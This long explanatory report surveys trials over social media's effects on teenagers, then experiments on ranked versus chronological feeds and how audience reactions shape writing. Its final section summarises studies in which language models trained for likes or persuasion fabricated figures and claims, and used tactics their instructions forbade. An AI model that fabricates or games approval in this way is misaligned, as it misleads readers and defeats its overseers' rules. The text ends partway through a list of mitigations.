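The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. The jury found by 10 votes to 2 that the companies had designed the products negligently and that this was a substantial factor in harming her mental health. Meta and Google had argued that abuse and other events in her childhood explained her problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that in June the trial judge refused both companies a new trial.

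The verdict covers one person and several features, including autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations. It is therefore little evidence of how much harm the ranking alone caused, and no evidence of what would have happened to her with a different ranking. The $1 billion-scale cases brought by states have a similar problem, because they also combine many features and kinds of harm.

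In New Mexico, the jury considered whether Meta had misled the public about risks to young people, and counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, at $5,000 each. The judge then heard the claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) found that Meta designed features to maximise engagement and time spent, particularly for teenagers. This finding carries more weight than an exhibit alone because the judge had heard evidence from both sides. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the total at $942 million and reports that Meta stands by its record of protecting teenagers. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) describes a further penalty in October,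 from a separate case about privacy.

The judge's evidence included a Meta presentation from May 2020 that called interactions "the currency" of Instagram for teenagers. A diagram in it showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and therefore to less time spent. Another presentation, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. That figure doesn't establish that Instagram caused the behaviour, and the judge acknowledged evidence that many other factors affect young people's mental health.

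One exhibit describes tests in June 2019 in which Meta's staff found that Instagram recommended more accounts of minors to users who already followed minors. They also found that teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win children's trust to abuse them. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in little girls. A recommender that learns only from reactions has no basis for treating this interest differently from any other, so a company has to add a rule against it.

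Witnesses disputed what Meta's goal was. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email, shown in the Oakland trial, that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that Meta focuses on value to users and doesn't design its platforms to maximise time spent. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist said in Tennessee the goal was more sessions by teenagers, not more time, but admitted that the time they spent had also been rising.

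These statements could all be accurate for different years, and the 2016 email can't establish what Instagram optimised in 2026. But if fewer sessions mean less time spent, as the 2020 diagram suggests, a team told to increase sessions will often increase time spent as well. The change of target would matter more if a team could meet the new one by helping teenagers finish quickly, leave, and come back only when they wanted something.

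Neither of the last two trials fully tested these explanations. Tennessee reached a settlement, according to Hall (2026) in *Internal Meta documents were at the center*. The Oakland trial stopped in its second week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and make changes that included limiting teenagers' daily use, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The judge approved the deal but did not rule on whether the states' allegations were true.

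In Oakland, both sides quoted the same internal survey. The states told the jury that one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps, and Meta's lawyers pointed out that 41% felt positive. Anyone who saw only one side's exhibit would have had a misleading impression of the survey. Neither figure shows how the teenagers would have felt if they had spent the time on something else.

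## Audits and experiments on live feeds

The survey that both sides quoted in Oakland had no comparison group, but researchers outside the companies have run audits and field experiments that include a comparison. Audits of X have found clear differences between the posts its ranking selects and those a chronological feed would show. Most experiments that switched people between ranked and chronological feeds have found no change in how they feel about their political opponents.

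### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks, and each participant installed a browser extension. The extension copied the first 10 tweets from the participant's engagement-ranked feed while a cover on the screen stopped them from reading ahead. The researchers also collected the 10 newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

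The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would express more anger than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards people on the other political side (out-group animosity), both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

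Readers also felt a little happier after the ranked tweets, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the unpleasant emotions would fall, reasoning that people return to what cheers them up and that platforms keep the rankings that bring users back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

Overall, participants wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, even though ranking made people use the site much more in Twitter's own tests. They wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, which makes it harder to argue that Twitter was only giving people the angry politics they would have chosen for themselves.

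The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). Readers may also misjudge a stranger's anger, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and the results were in the same direction. A more serious limitation is that an audit captures a single moment, so it can't show whether a bad feeling about the other side lasts until the next day.

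### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build another feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the 10 highest of about 20. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and they made readers happier.

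But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Participants had mostly screened out attacks on their own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed also did not detectably improve how readers felt about the other side compared with Twitter's feed.

This side effect may partly result from the small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked about half of the 20, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. Many tweets also had equal scores, and the researchers broke those ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side. Nobody has used either version as a live feed, so the audit doesn't show whether people would keep reading it.

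### Replies and values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their values instead of with their opinions of single posts. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the posts for 19 values, such as caring, tradition and obedience to rules, and participants stated how much each value mattered to them.

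People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among the posts from those accounts, however, the values that X was more likely to promote correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

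Participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Some people presumably reply to a post because they object to it. X's formula raises a post's score for a predicted reply whatever the reply says, so Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts may receive more posts to argue with. The evidence for this loop is thin. It comes from one day of activity, in which 149 people produced 961 labelled reactions. Only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which would be about 65. The researchers say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

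### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University led an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds for its users. His team could therefore control the ranking, which researchers studying X or Facebook usually can't. The university's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how the team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate the large platforms. Another showed the newest posts first. The researchers designed the third, "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of the small group of users who post the most extreme material.

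Outrage and politics increased most in the engagement-based feed. Northwestern University reports that moral outrage and political content were roughly 37% higher than in the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% higher after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% can't describe political posts alone. Nearly a quarter of all posts on Bluesky contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57% increase would mean that almost 40% of posts in the engagement-based feed were political.

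The engagement-based feed also led participants to overestimate how much the users in their network disliked the other political side. Participants misjudged how acceptable their network found toxic posts too, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction. A quotation in the press release implies that they overestimated their network's tolerance, while Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated it. The Kellogg Insight version is more likely, because the result surprised the researchers, and an overestimate would have matched Brady's earlier argument that charged posts make people think others accept extreme views. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often attract objections, and readers who see those objections conclude that their network disapproves.

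Participants' posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly, and hardly any of them reacted to toxic posts. A small group produces most of the reactions to such posts, and engagement-based ranking can then spread the posts to people who would never have reacted.

The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and people who used it judged their network's norms more accurately. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. The chronological feed, which needed no special design, also reduced contentious posts.

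How much credit the new design deserves depends on how it worked, and the sources describe it differently. According to Kellogg Insight, it only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement-based rankings usually amplify, and did not assess content. The press release says that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. If the ranking used toxicity scores directly, part of the fall in toxicity followed automatically from the design. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the engagement-based feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial one, which has far more data about each user.

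### Hiding toxic posts

People may enjoy a calmer feed more and still use it less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured use directly in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. A model estimated what share of human raters would call each post, comment or reply toxic, and the extension hid everything above 30%.

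The extension removed 7% of what the group would have seen and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. Their use of the sites then fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index of time, reactions, posts, advertisements seen and other measures. The overall drop was small, but on Facebook people spent 9.2% less time and saw 27% fewer advertisements, and on Twitter they saw 6% fewer. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites that the extension didn't alter, such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose some of its audience to one that doesn't.

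Participants' own posts and comments became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. People who see fewer insults also have fewer to answer, which may be enough to explain the fall.

Hiding any 7% of a feed chosen for engagement might have reduced use. The researchers didn't test this directly by hiding a random 7% from another group. But they checked that the mix of topics barely changed, and they cite a Facebook experiment in which showing people fewer like-minded posts did not affect the time they spent.

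The researchers also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. They were then asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount, and participants found a post with swearing more entertaining than the clean version. So a click on the comments may be a sign that someone enjoyed a rude joke, but it can also come from someone who would rather not have seen a hateful post.

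### Random posts in India

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports a much larger change to the feed. An Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, switched off personalisation for 2 million of them and kept its normal ranking for a comparison group of 6 million. An earlier draft (Kalra, 2024) explains the method. Like X's Phoenix, the platform's recommender represents each user as a list of numbers learned from past reactions. For the 2 million, the platform replaced this list with random numbers close to the average user's, so their own history no longer affected what they saw. The change ran from February to December 2023, and users didn't know they were in an experiment.

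Kalra counted posts as toxic if they were political and a Google model scored them as abusive. Most of these posts attacked India's Muslim minority. Over a month, people in the comparison group viewed 247 posts on average, 19 of them toxic. People shown random posts viewed 14% fewer posts and 27% fewer toxic ones, so about half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing less of everything. The toxic share of their views fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%.

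These averages combine opposite effects. Users who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts saw 49% fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10. Personalisation had been showing more of these posts to people who reacted to them and fewer to people who didn't.

Time on the platform fell by 35%, a large loss for a company that sells advertising. Users with the most toxic feeds cut their viewing most, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other apps. People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra takes this as evidence that users look for posts that match their tastes, and that those tastes limit what a change to the ranking can achieve.

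That conclusion may be too strong, because Kalra's model assumes fixed tastes and the users had already spent months or years with the personalised feed, which may have helped to form theirs. The survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and it could have detected a change of about 5 percentage points. But few of those invited responded, and those who did may not be typical.

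### Instagram's claim about chronological feeds

Australia's government wants platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued against the plan at a press briefing on 10 September 2026. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, that satisfaction scores drop sharply, and that the feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in late November that the bill had passed another stage in the Senate.

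The company made this claim about its own tests while campaigning against a law, and "as much as 50%" may describe the worst case rather than the average. A fall is believable, because use also fell in Twitter's tests of mostly chronological feeds and in the Indian experiment. The complaint about publishers also has independent support. On X in 2023, news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in chronological feeds, compared with 11% in ranked feeds. Whether that is a fault depends on what a user wants, and the regional newspaper with a report about lead in the water would see it as an improvement.

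The claim about satisfaction is harder to assess. Bluesky users had a good experience with a chronological feed, and the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit preferred the ranked tweets only slightly. Instagram may be different, since many people there follow shops and celebrities as well as friends. Constantin points out that Mosseri's engagement figures don't show harm to users, because the bill's supporters regard time on the app as the problem. Constantin also argues that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

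In an earlier question-and-answer session that Social Media Today reported, Mosseri said that some people in each test were happy with the chronological feed, many forgot they had it, and the group as a whole used Instagram less and less. These different reactions matter for the Australian plan, because an average over people whom Instagram assigned to the feed is weak evidence of how it would affect those who would choose it. A law that only offers the choice could please the people who like the feed without making the others worse off, although a prompt that pushes everyone to decide might have a larger effect.

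### Effects on political attitudes

Academics working with Meta tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and published the results in 2023. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), chronological feeds reduced engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment started. Related studies on Meta's platforms, including one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, didn't find an effect on attitudes either.

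Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the Meta study's design had hidden an effect. Nearly everyone on Facebook already had a ranked feed, so the study could test only what happens when someone turns ranking off. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test turning ranking on as well as off, without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

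People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative than people who stayed. For example, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

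Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed did not reverse the effect. People who switched differed by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, and this group was large enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12. Affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change with either switch. Turning ranking on had an estimated effect of −0.004 on a combined measure of the two.

The researchers also used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 22% in the chronological feed. The share of conservative posts was also higher in the ranked feed, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%, while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher.

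People who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end. This would explain why turning ranking off had no effect, since a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. In a smaller group for whom the researchers had data, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts after seven weeks of ranking than they would have without it.

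The explanation fits the data but isn't proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. But people who seek out a hidden setting may differ in ways that no survey recorded, and may react differently to the same posts. About one participant in seven reported not using the assigned feed most of the time, so the measured effects are probably smaller than the true ones.

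### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments that asked about attitudes or perceptions differed in almost every respect.

| Study | Change to the feed | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta election study | Ranked to chronological | Up to three months in 2020 | No detectable change in polarization or political attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues | None; people rated tweets from both feeds | One sitting in 2023 | Worse feelings about the other side after ranked tweets |
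| Gauthier and colleagues | Both directions | Seven weeks in 2023 | More conservative views after turning ranking on; no change in polarization |
| Kalra | Personalised to random | Most of 2023 | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Northwestern University | Random assignment to one of three feeds | Eight weeks in 2024 | Engagement-based feed made other users seem more hostile to the other side |

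The studies measured different outcomes, which explains much of the conflict between them. Milli and colleagues asked how a tweet had just made people feel about the other side, whereas the Meta researchers asked about people's general feelings weeks later. Tweets can annoy a reader without changing their opinion of Republicans two months later. Friends, television and years of earlier experience also shape that opinion. On Bluesky, the ranking changed a third outcome, what people thought others felt.

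Some attitudes also change more easily than others. Many people in 2023 had less settled opinions about a new criminal investigation than about the party they had always voted for. The seven-week X experiment changed participants' opinions about the investigation but not about the parties. Researchers who measure only polarization could therefore miss a real political effect, and they could overstate how much a feed divides people if they measure only views on the news.

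Switching people to a chronological feed also doesn't fully show what would happen without engagement-based ranking. Suppose a resident of the estate with lead in its water follows a furious local campaigner because the ranked feed kept recommending him. If the resident switches to the chronological feed, the campaigner's posts stay, and may become more prominent if he posts ten times a day. The comparison leaves out how ranking has already influenced which accounts people follow and what those accounts write, so it probably understates the total effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether, and so lost those accounts too, reduced polarization.

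Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of them may cancel out. On X, the switch showed users fewer posts from activists but more than twice as many from news organisations. A narrower change can have a clearer effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that kept the ranked feed and moved only hostile partisan posts up or down. This changed how people felt about the other side. The null result from Meta is good evidence that a few months of chronological order do little to reduce polarization among existing users, but much weaker evidence that the posts in a ranked feed have no effect on it.

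Differences between the platforms probably explain some of the rest. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and rankings, and the Meta study took place during a presidential campaign, when many people had already made up their minds. The conservative shift on X reflects what its ranking promoted in one summer, so a ranking that promoted liberal posts might have moved opinion the other way. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 tests with artificial accounts and found that TikTok's recommendations also treated Democratic and Republican accounts differently. Tests with artificial accounts can't show whether recommendations change users' opinions, and nobody has yet repeated the X experiment on TikTok, where users rely almost entirely on the recommender rather than on a feed of accounts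 they chose.

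## What writers and language models learn from audience reactions

The experiments on live feeds changed which posts people saw, but not how other people wrote them. Writers see the reactions to their posts and can adjust the next one. Language models can also learn from reactions, and from far more of them than any one writer receives.

### Likes and outrage

Before leading the Bluesky experiment, William Brady studied whether likes and shares teach people to express moral outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) define outrage as an emotion such as anger or disgust at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's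 nomination to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

The researchers compared the reactions to a user's outraged tweets on one day with how much outrage the user expressed the next day. They adjusted for the number of followers, how often the user tweeted, the previous week's outrage and the reactions to other tweets. When reactions to outrage doubled, for example from 5 likes and shares to 10, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra outraged tweet every four days. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer. These users may already have learnt what their followers reward, in which case the daily figure understates the total effect.

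These results are correlations. If a scandal runs for two days, a user and their followers may both be angry throughout, which would raise the likes on the first day and the outrage on the second. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for events that affected everyone on a given day, but this would not account for a story that mattered only to one user's circle. Users with more politically extreme contacts also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, but this may be because people who are often outraged choose such contacts.

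Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 120 people in each, to test cause and effect. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network and then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, with an incentive to collect likes. In one experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. The feed also affected which tweet participants chose first. After a feed in which three quarters of the tweets were outraged, they favoured outrage by odds of about five to one.

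In the other experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, who learnt to choose those instead. The experiments therefore show that people can learn which style a network rewards. But participants were choosing from other people's tweets and had a reason to seek likes, so the experiments don't show how far people let those rewards change what they write under their own names.

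Likes also seem to affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found that models first developed to explain reward learning in animals fitted people's posting behaviour in four large datasets. In an accompanying experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long participants waited before posting again.

A ranked feed can strengthen this kind of learning. If it promotes an angry post, the writer receives extra likes and may take them as a sign that followers prefer the anger.

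### The Upworthy headline trials

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, ran thousands of headline trials. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen readers. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the comparison separates the effect of wording from that of topic, which planning tools can rarely do.

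Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These percentages are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views.

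Other features of a headline can matter far more than whether it contains a negative word. In one trial, four headlines had click-through rates ranging from 0.66% to 1.10%, and both the best and the worst contained a negative word ("crushed" and "troubling").

An editor would struggle to learn the effect of negative words from experience. The average headline in the study got about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, give or take 7 by chance. The one extra click from a negative word would be too small to notice in a single trial, though a model trained on thousands of trials could learn the effect.

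Lessons from past clicks can also go out of date. Upworthy's later stories had lower click-through rates than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues infer that its style worked best while it was new. A broader, less interested audience could also have lowered the rates.

Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published Upworthy's data, reported that 22% of its headline trials may not have assigned headlines at random. The likely cause was a cache that stored one version of a page and showed it to every visitor until that copy expired. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the affected trials and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a separate analysis of the same archive, also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks. Longer headlines and words such as "I" and "she" attracted clicks too, while "we" reduced them.

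### How creators respond

The Upworthy trials show what writers could learn from readers, but not whether writers changed their style as a result. BuzzFeed and several European political parties told Facebook that they had changed theirs, though they had a motive to blame the platform.

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) used a model to estimate how heavily AI had edited each post, and compared 559,149 posts with others by the same authors. More AI writing was associated with more engagement and more frequent posting.

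Comparing each author with themselves controls for lasting differences between authors, but not for changes in an author over time. Someone who starts to take social media seriously might begin using AI, post more often and choose better topics in the same month. The study also doesn't show that authors turned to AI because of their engagement figures. But if AI raises engagement, creators who watch those figures have a reason to keep using it.

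### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less truthful when they learn from an audience. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to get the most likes for the posts while staying faithful to the facts.

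The model wrote competing posts about each of 1,024 articles. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers, who each commented on two posts and picked one to like. Each reader had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning taught it to reproduce the post that most readers had picked, along with the reasoning it had written before that post. Text feedback also taught it to predict the readers' comments.

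To measure the effect of training, El and Zou had the trained and untrained models write posts about 1,024 other articles. Simulated readers chose between their posts, and another model, GPT-4o, checked each post for numbers that weren't in the article. El and Zou call such numbers disinformation. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave the number as 80.

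After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of the comparisons with its untrained version, 7.5 points above an even split. The share of its posts with added numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 to 49 posts in a batch of 1,024. In the paper's abstract, these results appear as a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% boost doesn't mean 7.5% more likes, because each reader had to like exactly one of two posts.

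The simulated readers saw the posts but not the article, so they couldn't tell a reported death toll from an invented one. If precise figures made a post more appealing, training would reward them whether or not they were true.

### Why the 188.6% figure doesn't generalise

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The table shows the percentage of posts with added numbers for both sets of readers. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the model trained with text feedback beat its untrained version.

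| Model and readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | 52.4% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% | 55.7% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% | 55.8% |

Of the eight trained models, three added numbers more often than before training and five did so less often. Llama became more popular with both sets of readers while adding fewer numbers, so a model can gain approval in this test without inventing more figures.

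The size of Qwen's percentage increase also depends heavily on its starting rate. With text feedback, Qwen reached 4.79% for both sets of readers, which was a rise of 189% from 1.66% in one case and 77% from 2.70% in the other. The untrained model hadn't yet learnt from either audience, so the difference between its starting rates presumably reflects chance variation in what it wrote. The increase is probably real, since even the smaller one amounts to 21 extra posts in 1,024. But the paper's margins of error come from repeating GPT-4o's check, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

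With text feedback, all four models ended between 4.8% and 5.7%, wherever they had started. They had all trained on comments by GPT-4o-mini and may have picked up some of its habits. Similarly, El and Zou are concerned that simulated readers may favour posts in their own style.

Some loss of accuracy may come from training on social media text of any kind. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made models less truthful on a standard test, and that training on Reddit posts did so about as much. El and Zou could have checked for this by training a model on randomly chosen posts, but they compared against an untrained model.

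The measure of disinformation is also narrow. It counts added numbers, so it misses invented quotations and false claims about causes, and it can count harmless rounding as disinformation. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 posts they checked, which supports its ability to find added numbers but not the use of added numbers as a full measure of falsehood.

The other two tasks gave more consistent results. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language, such as "take back", became more common in all eight trained models for each task. In the main experiment, 27% of Qwen's campaign speeches used populist language before training and about 30% did afterwards. Such language isn't necessarily false, but El and Zou hadn't asked for it. Compared with the 188.6% figure, these results are better evidence that training for approval can change content in unintended ways. The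 abstract pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, so the trade-off in elections looks tidier than it was.

El and Zou tested real people only on the sales task. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback, and they chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Simulated buyers had preferred the trained model's descriptions 55.9% of the time. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them and all concerned the same 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than it looks. The experiment also did not test whether people would like posts with invented figures, or would notice them.

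The paper warns of a "race to the bottom", but its language models never trained against each other over repeated rounds. Models of creator incentives, such as Immorlica and colleagues', include competition between creators, but they assume rather than measure how much effort tricks take.

### Simulated readers and real reactions

How far such results apply to real feeds depends partly on how well simulated readers imitate people. Jung and An (2026) tested this in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, using 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click-through rates. When they asked a small Qwen model which headline it would click, it picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right 72.1% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier trials, the small model was right 86.5% of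 the time.

Before this training, the small model favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less often. A writing model trained on feedback from such a model could end up producing question headlines that put real readers off. Jung and An suggest that a model trained on real clicks could supply the reward for a writing model instead, but they haven't tested this. This approach would work better for some reactions than others. When they trained the small model to predict from captions which of two short videos a person would watch for longer, it was right only 56% of the time.

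Simulated people also differ from real ones in what they share. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found that simulated respondents' willingness to share misinformation followed their belief in it almost exactly, but the link was much weaker in real people. A model trained on real shares might therefore learn to write posts that people pass on without believing. Experiments with simulated readers could understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

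Some systems learn from real reactions. Meta's AdLlama, which learnt from clicks on ads, raised the click-through rate in a live trial that didn't measure the ads' accuracy. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) describes a model trained on the most-liked YouTube comments. The comments it wrote scored 7.25 for predicted engagement, compared with 2.20 for those written by a model trained on random comments. The test used predicted likes, not real ones.

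*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a system that learns from live clicks. A language model writes several headlines for an article, and a bandit algorithm compares them with the original. Once there is enough data, another model chooses the headline it predicts each reader is most likely to click, without considering accuracy. Two residents of the estate could then see different headlines on the same report about lead in their water.

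### Keeping models truthful while training them to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran a related experiment with a stricter test for false claims, using records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small Qwen model with a fixed list of evidence played the prosecutor. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability.

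The smaller of two prosecutor models faced a stubborn juror who began with a 10% probability of guilt. It initially raised that probability by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps it raised it by 86 points, but its fabricated claims went from about one per trial to more than six. Models trained this way also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist. Logical arguments, like fabrications, were associated with larger changes in the juror's view, and the reward didn't distinguish between the two.

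Models can also make false claims without being trained on engagement, so a false post by a model that was trained this way is not necessarily a result of the training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses and classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims.

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the misleading and coercive tactics:

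- **Instructions:** A list of permitted and forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded during training. The model's written reasoning showed that it could identify the forbidden tactics, yet its arguments still used them.
- **Honest examples:** Training on 614 examples without forbidden tactics before the persuasion training also helped at first, but the improvement shrank as the model learnt to persuade.
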